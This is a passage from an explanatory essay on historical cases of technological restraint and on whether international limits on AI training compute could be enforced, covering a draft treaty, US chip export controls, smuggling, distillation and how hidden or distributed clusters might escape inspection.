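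Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, searched more widely in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He lists about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis. For centuries nobody built mechanized sawmills in England, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Two of the cases involve AI. The development of neural networks may have been delayed by decades because early funding went to a rival approach, and in the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency canceled a ten-year program to develop "machines that think".

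Some of his explanations are doubtful. He says electric cars lost to gasoline cars in the early 1900s because buyers saw gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the short range of the batteries could explain much of that. His main point is about evidence, however. When arms control fails, the weapons are there for everyone to see, and when someone drops an idea, it may survive only as a footnote. A simple formula shows how much this can distort the record:

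share of restraint among known cases = ru / (ru + (1 − r)b)

Here r is the true share of technologies that people held back, u is the chance that historians know about a technology that was held back, and b is the chance that they know about one that was built. If people held back half of the technologies they considered, but historians know about only 10 percent of those held back and 90 percent of those built, restraint will seem to occur only 10 percent of the time.

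Other biases work in the opposite direction. Someone who collects 160 cases of restraint has no matching list of technologies people built despite objections. Inventors also overrate untested ideas, so some of the abandoned projects may have been worth little. Nobody can calculate from such lists how often restraint succeeds. Individual cases are more useful, especially when different countries made different choices about the same technology.

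### Nuclear power in the United States

No American company began building a nuclear power reactor between 1977 and 2013, according to World Nuclear Association's *United States of America*. There was no national ban on building them. Protesters blocked individual plants from the 1960s onward, and federal regulators kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

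The case study also estimates what the country gave up. Under different rules, nuclear electricity might cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. If a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear plants instead of coal, the country would save $16 billion and avoid about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year.

It isn't clear that safety fears caused the halt, though. The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania turned much of the public against nuclear power, but orders for new reactors had already fallen from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

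Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, reply that utilities canceled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the Three Mile Island accident. They compare the United States with similar countries and estimate that it would have about 200 more reactors if the accident had not happened. Some of their other estimates are hard to believe. They suggest that without the accident the American grid would have nearly five times its present capacity, but they also write that demand for power was already growing too slowly for the plants that utilities had announced.

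Nuclear plants became more expensive to build for several reasons. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that the cost of a new plant more than doubled each time total nuclear capacity doubled. Indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Some of that money went to meeting new safety rules, but builders also became less productive.

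The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the long gap largely to cheaper gas and construction delays. An industry body has an incentive to blame regulators, so its emphasis on gas is good evidence that economics mattered. But economics doesn't explain everything, since France gets 70 percent of its electricity from the same technology, and Italians voted in 1987 to abandon it. Regulation probably helped make American nuclear power expensive, and the country could easily use coal and gas instead.

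That restraint is now weakening, partly because of AI. Data centers have increased demand for electricity, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that owners plan to restart three closed reactors. In November 2026 regulators issued a construction permit for four small reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas, their third permit for an advanced reactor project that year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). Dow has not yet decided whether to build them (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* argues that the government is speeding up nuclear development for AI in ways that endanger safety.

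### Cloned people, altered crops and supersonic airliners

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and governments quickly began to ban human cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* counts about 46 countries with formal bans, less than a quarter of all countries. The United States has no federal ban. The center's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* recounts that France and Germany proposed a binding UN treaty, but the United States and others wanted it to ban cloning for research as well. In 2005 the UN settled for a nonbinding declaration, worded so that countries could interpret it as they liked. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, found that later efforts at UNESCO to agree on a convention had made no practical progress.

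In 2007 a report from the United Nations University called human cloning inevitable, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. Nearly thirty years after Dolly the sheep, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Scientists have continued to disapprove of it even where no law prohibited it. But they gave up little by not cloning people. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, so the same method would be very dangerous for a child, and most people who want children can have them in other ways.

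European governments gave up more when they restricted genetically modified crops. The European Union approved no new ones between October 1998 and May 2004, and in 1999 several governments said they would block approvals. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. Since 2015, EU law has let each country ban cultivation without proving that a crop is dangerous, and most have done so. EU farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, a type of maize planted mainly in Spain.

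Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim's 2014 review of 147 studies found that genetically modified crops had increased farmers' yields by 22 percent and their profits by 68 percent on average, with larger gains in developing countries. European farmers probably missed out on smaller gains than these. Europe also kept importing huge amounts of modified soy for animal feed, so it restricted growing modified crops more than using them. The restriction has lasted about 28 years, although in December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules.

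In the United States, Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, after objections to its cost, its noise and its possible effect on the atmosphere. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flight over land, including routes such as New York to Los Angeles, because sonic booms rattled windows and woke people up. Britain and France built Concorde anyway, and from 1976 to 2003 it crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, roughly half the usual time. But it burned so much fuel that only two airlines bought it, taking 14 aircraft between them. The American ban was still in place in June 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it. For most of those 52 years, few airlines could have afforded the flights it prohibited.

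### A pause of seven months

The halt to some recombinant DNA work is the closest precedent for a pause in AI research. By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The committee was especially worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from viruses that cause tumors in animals. The letter had no legal force, but there is no well-documented case of anyone defying it.

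About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to end the general pause, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments and a continued ban on the riskiest ones. In 1976 the US government issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them within a few years, when the feared accidents had not happened. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

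Scientists held back a very valuable technology, but only for about seven months. They knew each other, published their methods and mostly depended on the same public funders, and very few companies were involved yet. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering would work in AI, because so many people have already built their careers in the field.

### Restrictions that failed

The founders of Mechanize list printing, industrial machinery and encryption among the technologies that nobody could hold back. Governments did fail to control all three, but they had different aims in each case.

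Rulers and churches mostly wanted to control what people printed. In 1515 Pope Leo X required printers throughout the Catholic Church to get approval before publishing a book. In January 1535, after Protestants had put up posters attacking the Mass, King Francis I of France banned all printing but suspended the order within weeks. By then, printers worked in more than 200 European towns, and those in Geneva or the Netherlands could publish what Paris and Rome had forbidden. England required licenses for most of the period until 1695, when Parliament let the law lapse. The Vatican kept its Index of Forbidden Books from 1559 to 1966. Censorship made some books rarer and more dangerous to own, but the number of books kept growing.

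Parliament tried to keep textile machinery in Britain. It banned the export of textile tools in 1774, added other machinery in the 1780s, and made it illegal for skilled workers to take their trades abroad. But customs searches could not stop workers from leaving with what they remembered about the machines. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789, and by the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 and lifted the export ban in 1843.

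Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in England in 1771, about 19 years before Americans got the technology. The ban may have caused part of that delay, though America also had few mechanics and little capital. If it did, then even though it didn't keep the technology secret, it helped British manufacturers keep their lead, which was most of what they wanted.

American encryption controls also aimed at keeping an advantage. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only software with short keys, usually of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found the right one in three and a half hours using a few hundred computers. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as many.

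Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and the government largely lifted the export controls in January 2000. The controls had lasted about a decade after PGP's release and made much foreign software easier to spy on.

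The export bans are poor evidence about whether people can hold back a technology they consider dangerous to everyone, because Britain wanted more spinning machines and the American government used strong encryption every day. The nearest parallel in AI is one country trying to keep chips or models from its rivals.

### Five features

The table compares the cases on five features that might explain the results. "Advantage" means what a company or state could have gained by going ahead. The judgments are rough, and others might fill in some cells differently.

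| Technology | Substitute | Advantage | Capable actors | Visibility | Agreement on harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Coal, gas | Moderate, slow | Dozens of utilities | High | Low | No new starts for 36 years |
| Human cloning | Other fertility treatment | Small, slow | Many laboratories | Medium | High | No confirmed birth |
| Modified crops, EU | Ordinary crops, imports | Moderate, quick | A few seed companies, many farmers | High | Low | Little planting for 28 years |
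| Supersonic airliners, US | Ordinary jets | Small | A few manufacturers | High | High for noise | 52-year ban over land |
| Nuclear weapons | Protection by an ally | Very large | Dozens of states | Medium | High | Nine states have them |
| Recombinant DNA | None | Very large, but years away | Some dozens of laboratories | Low | High among biologists | Seven-month pause |
| Printing | None | Large, quick | Hundreds of workshops | Medium | Low | Spread |
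| Textile machinery | None as good | Large, quick | Several countries | Low | Not the issue | Spread after a delay |
| Strong encryption | None | Large, quick | Anyone with a computer | Low | Low | Spread |

All three failures involved a technology that offered a large, quick advantage and had no good substitute, as the Mechanize founders would predict. In the long-lasting successes, the technology had at least a partial substitute. But these features tend to occur together with others, and nine cases are too few to separate their effects. Encryption had no substitute, but anyone could also copy it secretly for free, and either fact might have been enough to defeat the controls.

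Restrictions on a technology seem able to last without agreement that it is harmful. Americans argued about nuclear power for decades, and European scientists mostly thought genetically modified crops were safe, yet the restrictions on both lasted. In each case a company needed official permission before it could start, so opponents only had to block approval. With cloning and recombinant DNA, where the law was weak or absent, restraint depended mostly on agreement about the harm.

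**Substitutes.** AI's position is in dispute. The Mechanize founders think AI that replaces workers has no substitute, while Drago thinks policy could create one.

Few people doubt that AI offers a large advantage, and it arrives in stages. Maas observes that some of the technologies people gave up had a long, uncertain path to completion, with nothing to sell along the way. A supersonic airliner earns nothing until it is finished, but AI companies can charge for each model while they work on the next. The military advantage is still in dispute.

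Few companies can afford to develop frontier AI, so in the number of capable actors it looks more like nuclear weapons than encryption. As costs fall, more actors can afford any given level of capability, and AI at that level becomes more like encryption.

**Visibility.** AI is easier to hide than a nuclear reactor but harder to hide than PGP. A large data center is easy to see, but a finished model is a set of files that someone can copy. AI Impacts adds that a data center training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognize.

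President Trump and the heads of some leading AI companies disagree about how dangerous AI is. The Asilomar scientists also disagreed about the size of the danger, but they agreed on who should stop and which experiments to postpone.

### Does restraint work only when little is at stake?

A skeptic could accept these cases and still say that people give up only what they can easily spare. Supersonic airliners and cloning fit that description. Nuclear power fits it in part, since AI Impacts' estimate of $16 billion a year is only about 2 percent of what the four largest AI investors plan to spend in 2026. Recombinant DNA mattered a great deal, but scientists gave up only a few months of research on it.

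Nuclear weapons are a much harder case for anyone who doubts that societies hold back technologies that promise large gains. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Maas counts between 31 and 38 weapons programs that states started or considered. If those include the programs of the ten states that built a bomb (the nine plus South Africa), about seven in ten ended without one.

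Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries promised never to build nuclear weapons and agreed to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they got access to nuclear power, and the five states that already had weapons promised to work toward disarmament. Enforcement concentrates on plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, because nobody can make a bomb without one of those materials. Many states could also rely on an ally's weapons instead of building their own. West Germany, Japan and South Korea, for example, had American protection, and the United States put strong pressure on its allies not to build nuclear weapons.

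The treaty did far less to restrain the powers that already had the bomb. In October 1949, a committee of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised the American government against a crash program to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered its development, largely because the Soviet Union might build one first. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

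The leading nuclear powers did accept some limits. They stopped testing weapons in the atmosphere, and the world's stockpile has fallen to about 12,000 nuclear warheads. But the United States and Russia can still destroy each other, so they mainly gave up weapons that added little to their security. Their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. The history of biological weapons shows the risk of relying on promises that nobody can check. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

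The skeptic's claim is therefore too strong. Dozens of states went without nuclear weapons, but they did so when stronger states wanted them to, protected them or threatened them. No state was strong enough to do the same to the United States or the Soviet Union. The United States and China lead in AI, and their companies would most need to slow down, so the history of the leading nuclear powers is more relevant, and it is much less encouraging.

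Restraint might also have to be more complete for AI than for past technologies. AI Impacts notes that the danger from most past technologies grew with the amount people built, while one powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Nuclear restraint can count as a partial success even though nine countries have the weapons, because none of them has used the weapons in war since 1945. Suppose that a single builder is enough for a disaster, and that each capable actor independently holds back with a probability of 95 percent. With five such actors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77 percent. With 35, it is 17 percent. If the danger from AI is of this kind, an agreement would have a much better chance of working while few actors can build such a system.

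*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) cites past restraint as a reason to stop. In a reply, Carl Shulman, who helped develop the race model with Armstrong and Bostrom, drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. He supports agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals but would oppose NATO destroying all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He similarly opposes an early pause by the United States alone, which he expects would narrow its lead and leave less time for safety work later. But he thinks the American and Chinese governments can stop their own companies from racing if they become convinced that the danger is serious and can assure each other that they are doing so.

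## Could a limit on AI development be enforced?

Washington and Beijing would both need something they can check before they could give each other the assurances Shulman has in mind. Most plans for enforcing a limit on AI start with compute because chips are easier to monitor than ideas or data. A government can't count the ideas in a rival's laboratory, and people can copy data without leaving a trace.

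### Why compute is the usual target

Training a frontier model takes too many chips to hide in an office. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so training the model in 100 days would take about 58,000 of them. Including its share of the servers and cooling, each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so together they would draw about 80 megawatts, as much as 65,000 American homes. The largest data centers draw several hundred megawatts. The buildings are visible in satellite images, and utilities know who is buying the power.

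The chips also come through a short chain of suppliers. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls them also controls the later stages.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print patterns on chips | ASML (Netherlands) for the most advanced type | Yes, a single seller |
| Chip factories | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Yes, three main sellers |
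| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | Partly |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms | Only for the largest clusters |

The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China the company's most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype of such a machine by 2025, but it had not yet produced working chips. Chinese factories make AI chips for Huawei with older machines, at higher cost and in smaller numbers.

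Controls near the top of the supply chain involve the fewest companies but take the longest to work, because a lithography machine can print chips for many years and the world already had the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January 2026. A cloud company can cut off a customer in a day, but there are far more cloud companies to watch.

### A draft treaty

MIRI's technical governance team has written out a full treaty, with commentary on each article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits are:

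| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Free |
| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

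The ban starts at a third of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and one five-hundredth of that used for Grok 4. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one at close to the present scale. The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so an owner of unmonitored chips could break the upper limit only very slowly.

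Compliance would work roughly like this:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds its larger clusters, brings them into declared facilities and submits a register of the chips. It updates the register every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any of them. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.
2. Monitors at the chip factories follow each new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared facility.
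3. A developer planning a medium-sized training run hands over its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an approved list.
4. Inspectors check what the chips are doing. At first they need physical access. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring devices built into the chips would take two to five years to develop.
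5. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers help to uncover anything a country has hidden.

The treaty would also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but think this one is necessary, because better algorithms would otherwise make up for the missing chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to track.

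Under the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Members respond first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those fail, they may disrupt the project by other means, and disabling chips is easier when their locations are known. Countries that don't join the agreement lose all access to AI chips.

These penalties would be credible against most countries, but much less so against the United States and China, which would form the executive council. The council could take new action only when both agreed, so if one cheated, the other would have to respond alone, with its own intelligence agencies and threats. Treaties between the nuclear superpowers worked the same way, and some lasted for decades, but only while both governments wanted them to.

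Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet, and they describe a version governments could adopt in stages. They expect little from partial measures. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

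### Aguirre's alternative

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes stopping short of AGI. He suggests capping training at about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit, and the speed at which anyone may run an AI at about 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Security features in the chips, like those that lock a stolen phone, would help enforce both caps.

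Aguirre relies more on ordinary law. Developers of AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm it causes even if they were careful. Developers of narrower or more controllable systems would get protection from this liability. One government could start with liability and reporting rules and negotiate the rest later. An international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, could lower the caps as algorithms improve.

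The cap on running AI addresses a danger that the MIRI draft mostly omits. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the world must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterward governments would have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing about three days of work for each day a person worked, so a limit on training alone may already be too late to keep AI from speeding up AI research.

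On the other hand, Aguirre's cap on training compute is about twice what Grok 4 used. If models trained at that scale are already dangerous, his plan would allow them. The high cap might also make governments more willing to accept his limits.

### The American export controls

The main real-world test of restricting compute is the American effort to keep advanced chips from China, which began in October 2022. The US government has not applied it consistently. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. According to Quartz (2026), this left a gap through which Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

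The administration then loosened one control and tightened others. Since January 2026 it has reviewed applications to sell China somewhat older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the seller to list remote users in China and several other countries. In May the administration clarified that companies need a license to supply Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. But it let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they already had, according to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026).

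Until November, a Chinese company could also rent American chips in someone else's data center. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate this rental market in Southeast Asia. A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

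The rule measures compute in "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. The threshold is 12 million. An H100 scores 15,824, so it takes about 758 H100s to reach the threshold, and they would draw only about a megawatt. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work between buildings. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face future restrictions. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, unless the buyer is American.

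### Smuggling and rented chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached Chinese companies, but the reported cases involve some of the best-known names in the industry. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Malaysia has since advised its data centers not to serve Megaspeed and six other companies on American blacklists (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026).

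In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, of breaking the controls to build its Kimi K3 model. He said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026)). He published no proof, and neither company answered requests for comment. A week later, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot was looking for more restricted chips to train a much larger model.

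Kratsios also said that Moonshot had trained K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, a technique called distillation. A company that distills a model doesn't need the chips that trained the original. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. Distillation lets Chinese developers make up for some of the chips they can't get, so the controls work less well if American companies don't also guard their models' answers.

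### What the controls have delayed

Chinese companies are visibly short of compute. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching K3 (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In November, users of DeepSeek's free service found new daily limits, and long conversations stopped partway through (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*).

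The shortage may now slow new models too. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). With a year between releases, its latest model would be up to a year old instead of up to six months, and about three months older on average, even if each release came as close to the frontier as before.

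Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defenses against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. The sources are unnamed, and Chinese companies have reason to persuade Washington that its controls are either useless or too harsh. But these companies also need to reassure investors, so they are unlikely to have invented a delay.

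Chinese companies have stayed fairly close to the frontier despite the controls. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports that K3 came close to the leading American models with comparatively little compute. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models have lagged by an average of about seven months since 2023. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says they may now fall up to nine months behind.

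AI advances so fast that even a severe shortage of chips would put a country only months behind, so a lag of seven months after four years of controls doesn't by itself show that the controls failed. The United States has about seven times China's share of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, a country with one-seventh as much would be about nine months behind (ln 7 ÷ ln 15 = 0.72 years). If it grows 50-fold, the lag would be six months. This comparison is crude, since Chinese firms also rent chips abroad and China would have fewer chips than the United States even without controls. Still, the actual lag is about what one would expect if chips mattered a great deal.

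Scarcity has also encouraged Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Z.AI's latest model, GLM-5.4, has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size. Methods like these will still work if the controls end.

A more basic limitation of the controls, for anyone who wants to slow AI everywhere, is that they move compute from one country to another. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reported that data centers in Asia that can no longer serve Chinese customers are looking for American ones, and that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent in less than a month. American developers can therefore train a little more cheaply.

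The controls do show what a government can do when it chooses to. Much of the overseas use was legal or fell into a gap that Washington had opened, so it is weak evidence on whether enforcement is possible. The smuggling cases are more worrying for a treaty, although under one, Chinese officials would also look for hidden chips instead of helping their companies get them.

*China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported in July that Beijing might also tighten export controls on AI and semiconductor technologies and restrict foreign purchases of its advanced technology startups. The measures could appear in the next revision of China's export control catalogue. Neither government is trying to slow its own companies, but a joint limit would need lists, licenses and inspectors, as export controls do.

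### How a cap wears away

A cap on compute limits capability only as long as a given amount of compute buys the same capability. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

what a fixed cap allows, measured in today's compute = cap × g<sup>t</sup>

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithms become 3× more efficient each year. At that rate, developers working under a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could, after two years, achieve what takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations today. At Anson Ho's more recent best guess of 10× a year, they could achieve what takes 10<sup>26</sup> today. The table also includes the ends of Ho's range, 2× and 50×.

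| Gain per year | What a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> allows after two years | Time until it allows a model like Grok 4 | H100s that can do what 16 do now, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 9.0 years | 4 |
| 3× | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.7 years | 1.8 |
| 10× | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.7 years | 0.16 |
| 50× | 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.6 years | 0.006 |

The last column is the most troubling for enforcement. At 10× a year, inspectors would have to monitor anyone with a sixth of an H100, about one high-end gaming graphics card, to keep the same control over capability. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumers' computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, and the next such invention might come without warning.

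But those rates apply only while companies keep training larger models, which a cap would prevent. If 88 percent of software gains appear only at larger scale, as one reconstruction of past progress implies, a cap would eliminate that share. A gain of 3× a year would shrink to about 1.14× (3<sup>0.12</sup>), and one of 10× to about 1.3×. After two years, the cap would allow only 1.3 to 1.7 times what it allowed at first. These estimates are probably too low, because developers could still distill today's large models into small ones, and AI agents could search for better algorithms. The true rate probably falls between these figures and those in the table, and an enforceable ban on research would lower it.

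Regulators can also lower the cap. To cancel two years of progress at 10× a year, they would have to cut it from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which 16 H100s can perform in a week. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency, after which either the United States or China can veto the change. Caps on compute can therefore hold for some years, but each year inspections would have to become either better or more intrusive.

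### Open weights

Inspectors cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, many of them open. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models have since gained more users overseas, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off a debate in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should ban them.

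Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using open models, and aim only to prevent major improvements to them. They would limit further training to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could own without declaring them, would reach that limit in about 73 days, so small groups could still adapt an open model substantially. Whatever developers publish before an agreement sets the minimum capability that everyone will have afterward. Open weights are therefore a stronger argument against delaying a limit than against having one.

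### Secret projects

A government could sign an agreement and hide some of its chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data center with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet 1,000 H100s could reach the draft agreement's upper limit in 12 days.

However, breaking the limit is much easier than catching up with the frontier. With the same methods, repeating Grok 4's training would take about 16 years on 1,000 H100s, or about 19 months on 10,000. Small hidden clusters become dangerous mainly if algorithms keep improving, which is the draft's main reason for restricting research.

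The bigger problem is the number of chips that already exist. If inspectors accounted for 99.9 percent of the 15 million H100 equivalents in the world in January 2026, they would still miss 15,000. Those would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training in about 13 months. But their owner would have to gather them in one place, supply about 21 megawatts of power and find researchers who could keep the project secret for a year. Each step would give inspectors another chance to discover it.

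The number of chips also affects how much time other countries would have to react if a government openly left the agreement. That government could restart large training runs quickly because it would still have its data centers. Scher and colleagues consider an alternative in which countries dismantle their chips and the factories that make them, so that rebuilding might take a decade or more. The researchers chose the milder version so that people could keep using existing AI.

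### Spread-out training

Developers might also divide a training run among many sites, each too small to attract attention. In 2024 the American startup Prime Intellect trained a model of 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s across three continents. Each machine had eight of the chips, half the number that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep without declaring them. The run took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, more than the draft would allow without approval.

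The draft addresses this by counting chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, and by limiting their combined memory, which makes it harder to split a large model among small sites. A training run spread across such sites would clearly be illegal, but inspectors would still have to notice it. Matching a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s would take 625 sites with 16 chips each, and all of their owners would have to keep the secret. Internet connections are also much slower than the cables inside a data center, although researchers keep finding ways to send less data between sites. For now, spreading chips out works better for secretly training a medium-sized model than for reaching the frontier.

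### Surveillance and concentrated power

The last objection is that a government that can see every large cluster, read developers' training data and question researchers about their work could use those powers against its critics. Under the MIRI draft, the Chinese government could also veto the training of any medium-sized model anywhere in the world.

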